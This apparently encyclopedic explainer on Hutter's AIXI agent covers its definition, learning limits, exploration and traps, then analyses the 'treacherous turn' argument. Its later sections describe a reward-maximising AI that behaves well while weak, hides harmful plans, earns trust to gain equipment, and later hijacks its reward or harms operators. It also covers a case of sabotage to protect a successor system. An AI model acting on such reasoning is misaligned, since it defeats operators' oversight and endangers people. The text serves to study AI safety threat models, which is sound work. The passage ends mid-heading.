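# AIXI, and whether it would stay benign until it had dangerous capabilities

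## What is AIXI, and what does it assume?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out ignorant of its world, learns about it by acting, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The definition combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best plan for an agent that already knows how its world behaves. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, describes how to predict a sequence of data when nobody knows what produces it. Hutter replaced the known world in decision theory with Solomonoff's probability distribution, which he wrote as the Greek letter ξ (xi). One reading of the name AIXI is "AI with ξ".

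No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a standard for comparing other agents. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but says the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

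AIXI's exact definition also makes it useful for studying an old worry that a reward-driven machine might please the people who run it while it is weak, then turn on them once it has the means. If the machine is only vaguely described, each side of the argument can assume whatever properties support its case. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) left open whether such an agent would be benign or would "behave psychopathically and kill or enslave humans", but hoped that mathematics might eventually settle the question.

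### The loop of action and percept

An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent emits an action, such as a limb movement or a line of text, and the environment then returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

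The "environment" is everything outside the agent, including the room, the weather, the operators, and the device that sends the reward. Mathematically, it is only a rule that assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. Much of machine learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, that the rules of the world don't change, or that an agent can always recover from a mistake. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI's framework needs none of these assumptions. For example, people in the environment may respond in the millionth cycle to something the agent did in the first.

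In reinforcement learning, the agent's task is to find a policy that collects the largest possible total reward up to some horizon. The reward may be rare. A chess player might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move, so an agent that considered only its next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening to another. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, adds that a finer reward, such as one based on counting the pieces on the board, would still produce very bad chess in an agent with a horizon of one move. He makes the reward a separate part of the percept because people will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

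An agent that knew the true environment, which Hutter writes as μ, could calculate the average total reward of every policy under μ and follow the best one. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and doesn't claim it is new. He observes that with unlimited computation, this approach makes chess trivial but leaves driving a car unsolved, because nobody has managed to state that problem precisely. He proposes AIXI, an agent that has to do well without being told μ, as a way to state it.

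### A prior over every computable world

Suppose a fair coin supplies the program for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. The chance that the first three flips spell out one particular three-bit program is 1/8. For a six-bit program it is 1/64, and for a program of ℓ bits it is 2 to the power −ℓ. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x when the coin writes the program:

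$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the machine, p runs over programs, ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and x* stands for any output that starts with x. The sum counts only minimal programs. None of these is the beginning of another, so their total weight cannot exceed one.

Short programs dominate the sum. A string of a million ones has a high prior probability because a very short program can produce it, while a typical random string has a tiny one because it has no description much shorter than itself. The length of the shortest program for x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). That program contributes one of the terms in the sum, so ξ(x) is never less than 2 to the power −K(x). Hutter often credits the idea to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Ockham, who advised preferring the simplest. The sum includes every program that fits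 the data, and ten extra bits of length reduce a program's weight by a factor of 1,024.

The case for this prior over other ways of favouring simplicity rests on a theorem Solomonoff proved in 1978, which shows that predictions from ξ converge on the true probabilities whenever some program can compute them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* bounds the expected squared error in the probability of the next bit, summed over all time. Up to an additive constant, the sum is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the true distribution. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 347. Because the total is finite over an infinite future, the errors must shrink towards zero. The result depends only slightly on the choice of universal machine, since switching machines changes program lengths only by a constant. However, *Embedded Universal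 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that under some universal priors AIXI never comes to act optimally.

The theorem applies to a predictor that doesn't affect the sequence it predicts, but an agent's actions affect what it will observe. Hutter therefore lets each program read the agent's actions as input and print percepts as output. The program must print the percept for each cycle before it reads the action for the next. Each such program is a complete hypothesis about the world, including how the world will respond to actions the agent has never tried. Its prior weight is again 2 to the power of minus its length.

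### The equation, term by term

In its simplest version, which Hutter likes to present as "the AIXI model in one line", the agent chooses its action in cycle k as follows:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In the formula, a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, q is a program that might be the environment, and m is the last cycle whose reward counts. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

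The innermost sum runs over programs that, given the actions the agent has taken, reproduce every observation and reward so far and then produce the particular future under consideration. A single wrong bit permanently rules a program out. AIXI learns only by this elimination, and its definition contains no separate learning rule, learning rate or special instruction to explore. Random environments need no extra treatment, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones, each with its own fixed sequence of chance outcomes.

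Every surviving program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, so the inner sum is the unnormalised probability of one possible future. The expression to its left is the total reward in that future, from the present cycle to the last.

The next part of the formula alternates maxima and sums. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each maximum picks the best action for a cycle, given whatever the agent will have seen by then. The choice of action for cycle k+1 sits inside the average for cycle k because the agent will have received the percept of cycle k before it has to make that choice. Computer scientists call this pattern expectimax. A chess program similarly picks the best move for itself, but it assumes its opponent will make the most damaging reply instead of averaging over the possible replies.

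Recent papers give an equivalent but more compact definition. They first add up all the environments, each weighted by its prior, into one "mixture environment", and then, as in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), define AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. "Optimal" here means that AIXI gets the highest average reward over all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior. An agent designed for one particular world will usually beat AIXI there.

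### An example with three programs

Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right, and only three programs fit its history so far. Each program's rule for giving reward is the same in every cycle.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/11 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/11 | 0 | 1 |

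The weights add up to 11/64, and dividing each weight by that total gives its share. (AIXI's equation omits this division, which scales the values of both actions equally and so doesn't change which is higher.) With a horizon of one cycle, left is worth 8/11 × 0.5, or about 0.364, and right is worth 2/11 + 1/11, or about 0.273, so AIXI goes left.

Now suppose that left gives a reward of 0. Program A predicted otherwise, so this single percept cuts its share from 73 per cent to zero. B and C keep their two-to-one odds, and their shares become 2/3 and 1/3. Both predict a reward of 1 for right and 0 for left, so AIXI switches to right. If right then gives a reward of 1, B and C both remain, and the odds between them stay the same until the agent observes something that the two programs predict differently.

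An improbable hypothesis can determine what AIXI does if the reward at stake under it is large enough. If going right in the example instead earned a reward of 1.5 under B and C, its expected reward at the outset would be 0.409. AIXI would then go right at once, even though it assigns a probability of 8/11 to the hypothesis under which going right earns nothing.

An example with a horizon of two cycles and the original rewards shows what the alternation adds. If the agent had to commit in advance to a fixed pair of moves, the best pair would be left twice, worth 8/11, or 0.727. AIXI can choose its second move after seeing the first percept. It goes left, then goes left again if that earned a reward and right if it did not. This plan earns 0.5 twice under A, and 0 and then 1 under B or C, so it is worth exactly 1 whichever program is true. The difference of 0.273 is the value to the agent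 of the information in the first percept, and the equation includes it automatically.

The real sum contains infinitely many programs, including some that agree with A for the first thousand cycles and then do something else entirely. Experience up to that point can't rule these out. They carry less weight than A because they have to specify when the change happens. A typical number near 1,000 takes about ten bits to write down, which lowers their weight by a factor of roughly a thousand.

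### How far ahead to look

The number m in the equation is the agent's lifetime, which someone has to choose. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. That judgement predates the results on badly chosen priors. If the operators know when they will switch the agent off, they can set m to that date. Otherwise they can discount, multiplying the reward of each later cycle by a further factor γ below one. Discounting also introduces a time scale, about 1/(1−γ) cycles, so with γ = 0.99 the agent cares mainly about the next hundred cycles. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, reasoning that people seldom plan for many more years than they have already lived.

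Without a horizon, an agent may put off its rewards forever. In Hutter's example, an agent earns rewards only on holiday, and may take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. If it has 90 days to live, it does best to work for the first 9 and rest for the remaining 81. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only 60 days off. An agent with no last day can always do better by working a little longer first, so it works forever and collects no reward. For similar reasons, Hutter's basic definition uses a finite m, finite sets of actions and percepts, and bounded rewards, which together guarantee that a best action exists.

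### What the definition takes for granted

AIXI receives reward as part of its percept, as a number on an input channel. The equation contains no other description of what the operators want. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines its battery level and bodily condition with marks from a teacher. The programs AIXI uses as hypotheses must compute these marks from something, just as they must compute the camera image. One program might compute the marks from the quality of the robot's work, and another from whatever signal enters the channel. AIXI can distinguish between these hypotheses only by their lengths and by further percepts.

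AIXI also assumes that some program can compute its environment. Hutter argues in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) that modern physics gives strong evidence for this, at least for the relevant aspects of the world. Genewein and colleagues regard the assumption as widely accepted, though they mention Roger Penrose's objection that consciousness may involve physics no computer can simulate. The environment includes the operators, their habits and suspicions, and the lock on the laboratory door, so a program that computes the environment computes these too. The assumption also puts the true environment among AIXI's hypotheses, which Bayesian learning requires to work dependably.

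The agent, however, is not part of that computable world. Hutter models the agent and its environment as two machines that exchange symbols over shared tapes, each with a private work tape that the other cannot reach. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, where nothing in the game can overwrite how that person chooses moves. This separation matters a great deal once someone in the environment can switch the agent off.

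AIXI interacts with its environment only through fixed channels, its actions and percepts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this kind "dualistic". A physical computer also gives off heat, draws current, wears out, and keeps its memory on a disk that a technician can read. The model leaves out all of this unless it shows up as an action or a percept. Operators who want to rely on the model therefore have to work out what their machine's real channels are, because the model may omit some of them.

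Finally, AIXI is assumed to have unlimited computation. It can do any amount of calculation between receiving a percept and choosing an action, and the environment does not change in the meantime. But at the first cycle it has only the universal prior, and however well it reasons, it can learn how a particular lock works, or what a particular operator fears, only from percepts. It may also have no action that would reach the lock. AIXI can therefore have unlimited power to reason but very little means of affecting the world, and the argument over whether it would stay benign depends largely on how it behaves in that condition and how long the condition lasts.

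### Why no computer can run it

AIXI's innermost sum cannot be computed exactly. To weigh a history, AIXI must determine which programs reproduce it, but some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. A computer could run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add the weight of each one that reproduces the history. The running total would only rise and would approach the right value, but we could never tell how much remained to be added.

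Quantities of this kind are at least limit-computable, which means that some procedure produces guesses that eventually get arbitrarily close to the true value, but never indicates when they have done so. Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this was too optimistic. One obstacle is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either will do, but a computer that has only improving estimates may keep reversing their order and never settle on one. The other obstacle is that the standard definition of value over an infinite horizon considers only futures in which the interaction never ends, and no finite calculation can check that it never ends.

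Small changes remove both obstacles. Leike and Hutter rewrote the value as a recursion from one cycle to the next and required only that the agent's expected reward be within a chosen margin ε of the best possible, which makes the agent limit-computable. It chooses the same action as AIXI whenever the best action's expected reward exceeds the others' by more than ε, so arguments about what AIXI would do when much reward is at stake also apply to it. Nobody can compute its policy outright, though, because finding an ε-optimal policy is still undecidable.

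Hutter proposed a computable variant, AIXItl, from the start. By a formal measure, it does at least as well as any agent with a program of length l that takes time t per cycle, but its own computation time is of the order of t · 2^l, which is far too long for practical use. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first practical approximation. It replaced the full search over futures with random sampling, and the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors. The resulting agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

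## How would AIXI behave with unlimited computation while it is still learning?

AIXI reasons as well in its first cycle as it ever will. Before the first percept arrives, it already weighs every program and plans its actions through to the last cycle that counts. It can still gain knowledge as percepts rule programs out, and it may gain physical access, either because the operators connect it to more equipment or through its own actions. AIXI therefore wouldn't become dangerous by getting cleverer, and if it seems weak, that is because it lacks facts or anything useful to act on.

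With unlimited computation, AIXI could immediately work out whatever its history implies, but it would have to learn the rest by observation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a family of worlds in which one output out of N earns a reward and the others earn nothing. An agent can only try the outputs one after another, so whatever order it picks, there is a world in which it fails N − 1 times. Opening a lock with a million possible combinations could therefore take up to 999,999 failures, although the right combination takes about 20 bits to specify. AIXI would do no better than any other agent, because nothing in its history bears on the answer. An RSA private key, however, follows from the public key by arithmetic that takes ordinary computers far too long. Once AIXI had seen the public key and learned how RSA works, it could use the private key in the next cycle.

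### The first cycles

At the start AIXI has only the universal prior, under which the most likely worlds are those with the shortest programs. One such program might return the same percept forever, and another might give a reward whenever the action is 1. A program that computes a laboratory with people, a computer, and a cable that carries the reward is much longer. If it takes 1,000 bits and the program that rewards action 1 takes 20, the shorter program is 2^980 times as likely under the prior. AIXI chooses its first action to maximise expected reward across many simple worlds, so the people in the laboratory have almost no influence on it, and the action would look arbitrary to anyone watching.

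Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world. A robot controlled by AIXI would have to learn vision, language and motor skills from scratch, and he thinks it would need a teacher at first, because otherwise its battery would run out. Such an ignorant robot could still injure people by accident, for example by flailing a metal arm. But AIXI can hardly account for people in its plans while it gives so little weight to the programs that contain them.

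How long this lasts depends on the data. AIXI's hypotheses are deterministic programs, so a program that can't compute some detail of a camera image has to store that detail as bits, and each stored bit halves the program's weight. A longer theory outweighs a shorter one once it has saved more stored bits than its extra length. Suppose a theory of the room, with furniture and people, is 1,000 bits longer than a crude theory of coloured patches, but needs 50 fewer stored bits for every video frame. The two theories have equal weight after 20 frames, which is less than a second of video. After 40 frames, the theory of the room has 2 to the power 1,000 times the weight of the other. Random noise adds the same number of stored bits to both theories, so it doesn't delay the change. A learner with limited computation might take years to come up with the theory of the room, but AIXI has it among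 its hypotheses from the start.

AIXI could learn about its operators even faster from text. A program that models writers and what they write about predicts the next word better than one that only captures spelling. An encyclopaedia also describes computers and reinforcement learning, which a camera pointed at a workbench might never show. A chess interface gives AIXI only a few bits per move, and almost none of them depend on who built the machine.

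Hutter's own rule of thumb implies slower learning. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he considers an agent whose actions and percepts take about 65,000 bits per cycle and whose lifetime is about four billion cycles. He expects, but does not prove, that it will produce no useful output until the number of cycles exceeds the number of bits per cycle. At 25 cycles a second, AIXI would be useless for the first 44 minutes of a life of just over five years.

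### A limit on the total error

Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the total error in AIXI's predictions. In the simplest case, the world has no randomness and follows a 1,000-bit program. Suppose a predictor guesses each bit of data by a weighted majority vote of the programs that fit the data so far. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than one, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2 to the power −1,000, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however long it runs.

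For binary data from a world with randomness, the matching limit is the earlier bound on the total expected squared error, which is ½ K(μ) · ln 2 up to an additive constant. It holds because μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so ξ gives every string at least 2 to the power −K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. The natural logarithm of μ's probability divided by ξ's is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, which is about 693 for a 1,000-bit world, however long the string. That logarithm is a sum with one term per bit, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared error on that bit, so the expected squared errors add up to at most about 347. A probability that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so on average AIXI can be that far off on at most about 34,700 bits.

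In a random world, even a predictor that knows μ keeps making mistakes. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that ξ's extra mistakes grow only with the square root of that predictor's total. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) extends the convergence result for deterministic worlds to predictions many steps ahead, which a planning agent needs. These guarantees are for the exact mixture ξ. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor arbitrarily close to ξ on average can still make errors that grow exponentially with the complexity of the world.

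The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. In the deterministic example, the predictor might make 900 of its 1,000 wrong guesses in the first minute and the other 100 ten years later, when the operators move the machine to a new building. Informative data can speed up learning. Hutter argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that once the percepts contain most of a description of the world, in whatever form, only the missing part counts toward the bound on later squared errors. If 10 bits are missing, that bound falls from 347 to about 3.5.

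### Actions AIXI never tries

The theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions AIXI takes. Two programs might agree about everything except one command that AIXI could send over its network. In one program the command does nothing, and in the other it doubles the agent's reward for the rest of its life. Until AIXI sends the command, both programs predict every percept equally well, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. If the program in which the command does nothing is 10 bits shorter, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 in its favour after a billion cycles, even if that program is false.

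Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains a matching theorem about rewards. The reward that the agent expects from the policy it is following converges to the reward that this policy actually earns. The policy may still be poor, because AIXI can correctly predict the results of its own policy while being wrong about every alternative. Hutter, who noticed this problem early, showed that with a bounded horizon, AIXI's choices would approach the best ones if its predictions for untried actions improved in step with its predictions for the action it takes. He conceded that some relevant worlds lack this property.

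The errors AIXI keeps tend to be pessimistic. It tries plans it overrates and corrects its estimates from the percepts that follow, but it may never correct its estimate of a plan it underrates, because it doesn't try that plan.

AIXI can learn about an action without taking it. Suppose its camera shows a technician typing a command and a door opening. A program in which the command works for anyone is probably shorter than one that makes an exception for AIXI, so AIXI will probably predict correctly what would happen if it sent the command itself. An agent that has never strayed from its task may therefore have an accurate idea of what else it could do. But this depends on the prior, and no convergence theorem guarantees it.

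### When exploring is worth the cost

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI's equation already includes the value of information, so it implicitly determines how much AIXI explores. AIXI gets no bonus for novelty. Random static on a television is always new, but AIXI has no reason to watch it because doing so would not improve any later decision.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works through a small example. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the risky action will always give 0, 1/4 that it gives 1 from the first cycle, 1/12 that it does so from the second, and smaller probabilities for later cycles. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 in every cycle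 is worth 1. Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action in the first cycle, then keeping to it if it gives 1 and switching to the safe action if it doesn't, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.5875. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its own prior as AIXI does, must therefore explore early in its life.

Now suppose the agent tries the risky action in cycle 100 and gets no reward. It then assigns a probability of 1/103 to the action ever yielding a reward. Another attempt would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, while staying with the safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent doesn't try again. The safe action gives no information about the risky one, so the probability and the calculation stay the same in every later cycle. If the risky action starts to yield rewards in cycle 200, the agent will keep collecting only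 half of the available reward forever, while correctly predicting everything it sees.

### Orseau's result

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually do about as well as an agent that knew its world. The precise condition, weak asymptotic optimality, requires that in every computable world, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best available from its current position average out to zero over time. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of his proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

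Suppose AIXI has stopped trying some action in one world, and a second world is identical except that, from then on, this action would always give the maximum reward. AIXI sees the same history in both worlds, so it chooses the same actions and never discovers the reward. The second world is also computable, so it is a counterexample to the conjecture. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, states the theorem for every Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses include all computable worlds.

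*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) traces the failure to discounting. A discounting agent has to start using what it knows before it has explored enough, so it relies heavily on its prior, and a bad prior can mislead it permanently. Hutter had claimed success only for worlds "of relevance" and allowed for strange exceptions, but it isn't strange for a world to contain an untried action that would yield much more reward than the usual routine.

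Some agents do pass the test. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents one that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, its expected reward approaches the best available in every computable world. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved that, under one assumption about the world, agents that explore this thoroughly end up destroyed or incapacitated.

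### Traps

Even thorough exploration can't get an agent out of a trap, a situation in which no later action can recover the lost reward. The simplest example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has two possible worlds and two actions. In one world, choosing 0 in the first cycle leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle, and choosing 1 leads to no reward ever. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. An agent that knew which world it was in would choose correctly, but an agent that doesn't know has to guess, and either action leads to no reward in one of the worlds. More computation doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about its world until it has taken the one action that affects its reward. No learner can therefore guarantee nearly the best possible total reward in every computable world.

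A robot that has driven off a cliff can't recover, so the common assumption that every mistake is recoverable, which would remove the problem, doesn't always hold. Asymptotic optimality deals with traps by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current position. All policies do equally badly inside a trap, so Cohen and colleagues observe that a trapped agent is "(finally) acting optimally".

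The possibility of traps also affects how much AIXI explores. Suppose it earns 0.5 per cycle with a discount factor of 0.9, and an untried action has some chance of yielding 1 per cycle for ever. If failure loses only one cycle's reward, the action is worth trying when the chance of success exceeds about 9 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, 1 per cent is enough, because later rewards count for more. If failure means no reward ever again, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent under either discount factor. AIXI may therefore look cautious when it gives enough weight to programs that contain traps, but it may also walk into a trap that its prior makes look attractive. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) points out that the prior determines which of the two happens.

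### Ignorance and good behaviour

No theorem gives a cycle by which AIXI will understand that people run it and that its reward arrives along a particular cable. It could learn this within the first hour or only after years, and the error bound is compatible with both. AIXI may never learn a fact that matters only to plans it never tries. The operators can influence the timing through the data they supply, but they can't calculate it.

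They can't easily infer it from AIXI's conduct either. While AIXI gives little weight to the programs that contain the operators, it has no basis for planning against the operators, and if doing the task is the best source of reward it has found, it does the task. Its record then looks the same as that of an agent that would never harm anyone. But a single percept can reverse AIXI's choice, as in the earlier example with three programs. A page of text about how laboratories run reinforcement learning could have a similar effect, even after AIXI has done its task well for years.

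## Why might AIXI help people at first and harm them later?

AIXI does the task its operators set as long as it expects no other action to bring more reward. If it later finds a plan that could bring more reward but would harm people, it carries out that plan once success is likely enough. This argument does not depend on malice or on any change in how AIXI chooses its actions. It is best known as the "treacherous turn", but it is older than that name, and its early versions leave some steps unstated.

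### The selfish pupil

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated the AI developer Ben Goertzel on a mailing list. Goertzel leaned towards thinking programmers would learn how to give an AI good morals by raising a young one and rewarding it for the right behaviour, though he was far from sure this would be enough. Yudkowsky answered with a story in which such an upbringing fails and nobody notices.

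The programmer in the story believes that morality is a matter of rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow only linearly. The programmer therefore builds an entirely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it whenever it doesn't cooperate. The AI gets most of its information from the programmer, so it cooperates and appears to be learning to be good.

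The AI eventually becomes intelligent enough to work out that the programmer is wrong on both points. A superintelligent machine would gain more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them, and the AI's intelligence is growing much faster than the programmer thinks. By now the AI also understands deception, because nobody can explain the selfish case for cooperation without explaining cheating. It makes up an appealing theory of partnership between people and machines. It then offers to design a better antibiotic if it is allowed to experiment with protein synthesis, and a year later it has converted the whole solar system into computers.

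AIXI couldn't follow this story exactly. It never becomes more intelligent, so the programmer could mislead it only while it lacked the facts. But the antibiotic example fits AIXI well, because an agent that understands its situation perfectly may still have no laboratory, and useful work is one way to get the operators to provide one.

Yudkowsky proposed AIXI as a test for people who trusted their intuitions about training. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defined the agent completely, so nobody could defend a training plan by appealing to features the agent might turn out to have. Yudkowsky thought developers weren't ready to build a machine more intelligent than people if they hadn't noticed that their plan would end in disaster when applied to AIXI. Goertzel agreed that this kind of disaster could happen but found no basis in Yudkowsky's writings for estimating its probability. Yudkowsky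 conceded that nobody could formally prove it would happen, because that depends on which mistakes people make.

### Hutter's view and the dispute of 2012

In his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter had also warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He thought any intelligence superior to ours would be capable of this. He also considered an agent with nobody to manipulate, whose reward depends on its own survival. It might tamper with its reward signal directly, but he expected AIXI to resist doing so, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. At a conference in 2010, he said he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI wouldn't tamper with the signal.

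In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realised, after discussions with people at Yudkowsky's institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. When someone who knew Hutter asked him about this, Hutter replied that he had never said it and that these were mainly open questions. He pointed to his survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in which he had left open whether such an agent would be benign.

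Yudkowsky stood by his recollection but said he might have misremembered, and he agreed that people should hear about the denial. His colleague Carl Shulman had seemed to support his account, but the conversation Shulman remembered was with a different researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber. Yudkowsky also recalled Hutter responding to the worry with a variant of AIXI that hardly values the future. This variant would stay in its box pressing its own button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds.

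The surviving accounts don't establish who remembered correctly, so the 2012 claim is poor evidence that Hutter, AIXI's inventor, accepted the argument. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote in 2020, is better evidence. It predicts that AIXI would eventually degenerate into reward hijacking, which means getting reward by taking control of the process that issues it. That is a weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky attributed to Hutter, because an agent might take control of its reward without killing anyone.

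### Good habits

In a 2013 online debate, participants applied the argument to an AI with a long record of careful behaviour. One argued that people would have trained such an AI to avoid surprises long before it became powerful. If they told it to make humans happy, it would ask what they meant and show them its plans first. An AI that took vague instructions too literally would also do badly at simple jobs, so people would scrap it early.

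The reply was that a machine like AIXI would behave this way at first, because asking would be its only way to avoid a bad mark. Once it was powerful, it could physically stop people from giving bad marks. Both sides therefore predicted the same careful behavior early on and disagreed only about what would follow.

The first participant then pointed out that such a machine needn't kill anyone. It might run less risk by leaving in a spaceship with the reward button on board, and other AI systems guarding the world's resources might make a takeover too dangerous to attempt. (He also thought that most practical training methods, unlike AIXI, would get stuck on the first good strategy they found.) The possibility of escape by spaceship weakens the claim that people would die, though an agent that takes materials and equipment nobody gave it still isn't benign. The other AI systems would make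 a takeover less likely to succeed, and AIXI would take that into account.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern in 2014. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which, over decades, driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment, find that it becomes more cooperative as its intelligence increases, and let it out. Bostrom argues that the trend can reverse: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

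He describes two main ways this could happen. In one, the AI plans the turn, behaving well while it is weak so that it can grow stronger and attack later. In the other, it discovers a new way to achieve its goal. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers, making money and being pleasant. Then it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. It may not have intended any deception before then, but if it is still too weak to carry out the idea, it might hide it until it is strong enough.

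Bostrom also imagines an AI that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that gives them false confidence in the next system. AIXI has no reason to do this, because its equation adds up only the rewards that arrive on its own input channel, not a successor's.

*Practically a Book Review* illustrates the change from helping to harming with an AI rewarded for playing chess. Its best strategy is to play chess very well until it is strong enough to get away with killing everyone, and then to kill them and set its own reward as high as it can.

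### The argument in steps

Applied to AIXI, the argument runs as follows:

1. AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to its horizon.
2. Control of the process that issues its reward would pay AIXI more than doing its task, and AIXI will come to predict this.
3. The plans that would give AIXI lasting control involve harming people or taking things they did not hand over.
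4. For some time, AIXI either doesn't know of such a plan, or can't carry one out with good enough odds, or expects better odds later. During that time, doing the task well is its best course.
5. Eventually an immediate attempt has a higher expected reward than either waiting longer or doing the task for good.

It follows that AIXI helps people at first and harms them later.

By definition, AIXI chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. The claims that taking control of its reward would bring more, and that AIXI would learn this, need separate proof. Whether taking control requires harming people depends on the world AIXI is in. If the operators had given it a button that set its reward to the maximum forever, and nobody ever interfered, AIXI could take control without harming anyone.

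The argument can also fail because of timing. If a good opportunity to turn on the operators comes before AIXI has done anything useful, there is no helpful period. If no opportunity becomes good enough, AIXI keeps doing its task, and the operators are safe even though it would have turned on them in other circumstances.

### Ignorance, inability and waiting

AIXI's early good behaviour could have three different causes, and they call for different precautions.

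While AIXI is ignorant, as in its first cycles, it gives almost no weight to programs in which the harmful plan works, so it has no such plan to hide. More information could change this suddenly, as when Bostrom's AI thinks of the electrodes. Operators who want to keep AIXI ignorant for longer have to restrict what it can observe, which also makes it less useful.

AIXI may also know exactly what it would do with a robot arm and a key to the server room, but have neither. An attempt without them might have a one per cent chance of success, while the task offers a high reward. AIXI then complies because complying has the higher expected reward. More facts won't necessarily change this, but new equipment might. Operators can keep the agent compliant by withholding equipment, provided they have identified everything it could use.

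If AIXI is waiting to attempt something harmful, it chooses its present actions partly for their effect on the odds of that attempt. It might do excellent work to gain the trust it needs from the operators, so that they connect it to a laboratory. Restricting its information or equipment may delay the attempt, but rewarding its good work doesn't make an attempt less likely if the rewards come with more access.

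A single agent could behave well for each of these reasons in turn. It might be ignorant for the first hour, unable to act for the next month, and waiting for a delivery of equipment for the following year, and its operators would see good behaviour throughout.

### When to make the attempt

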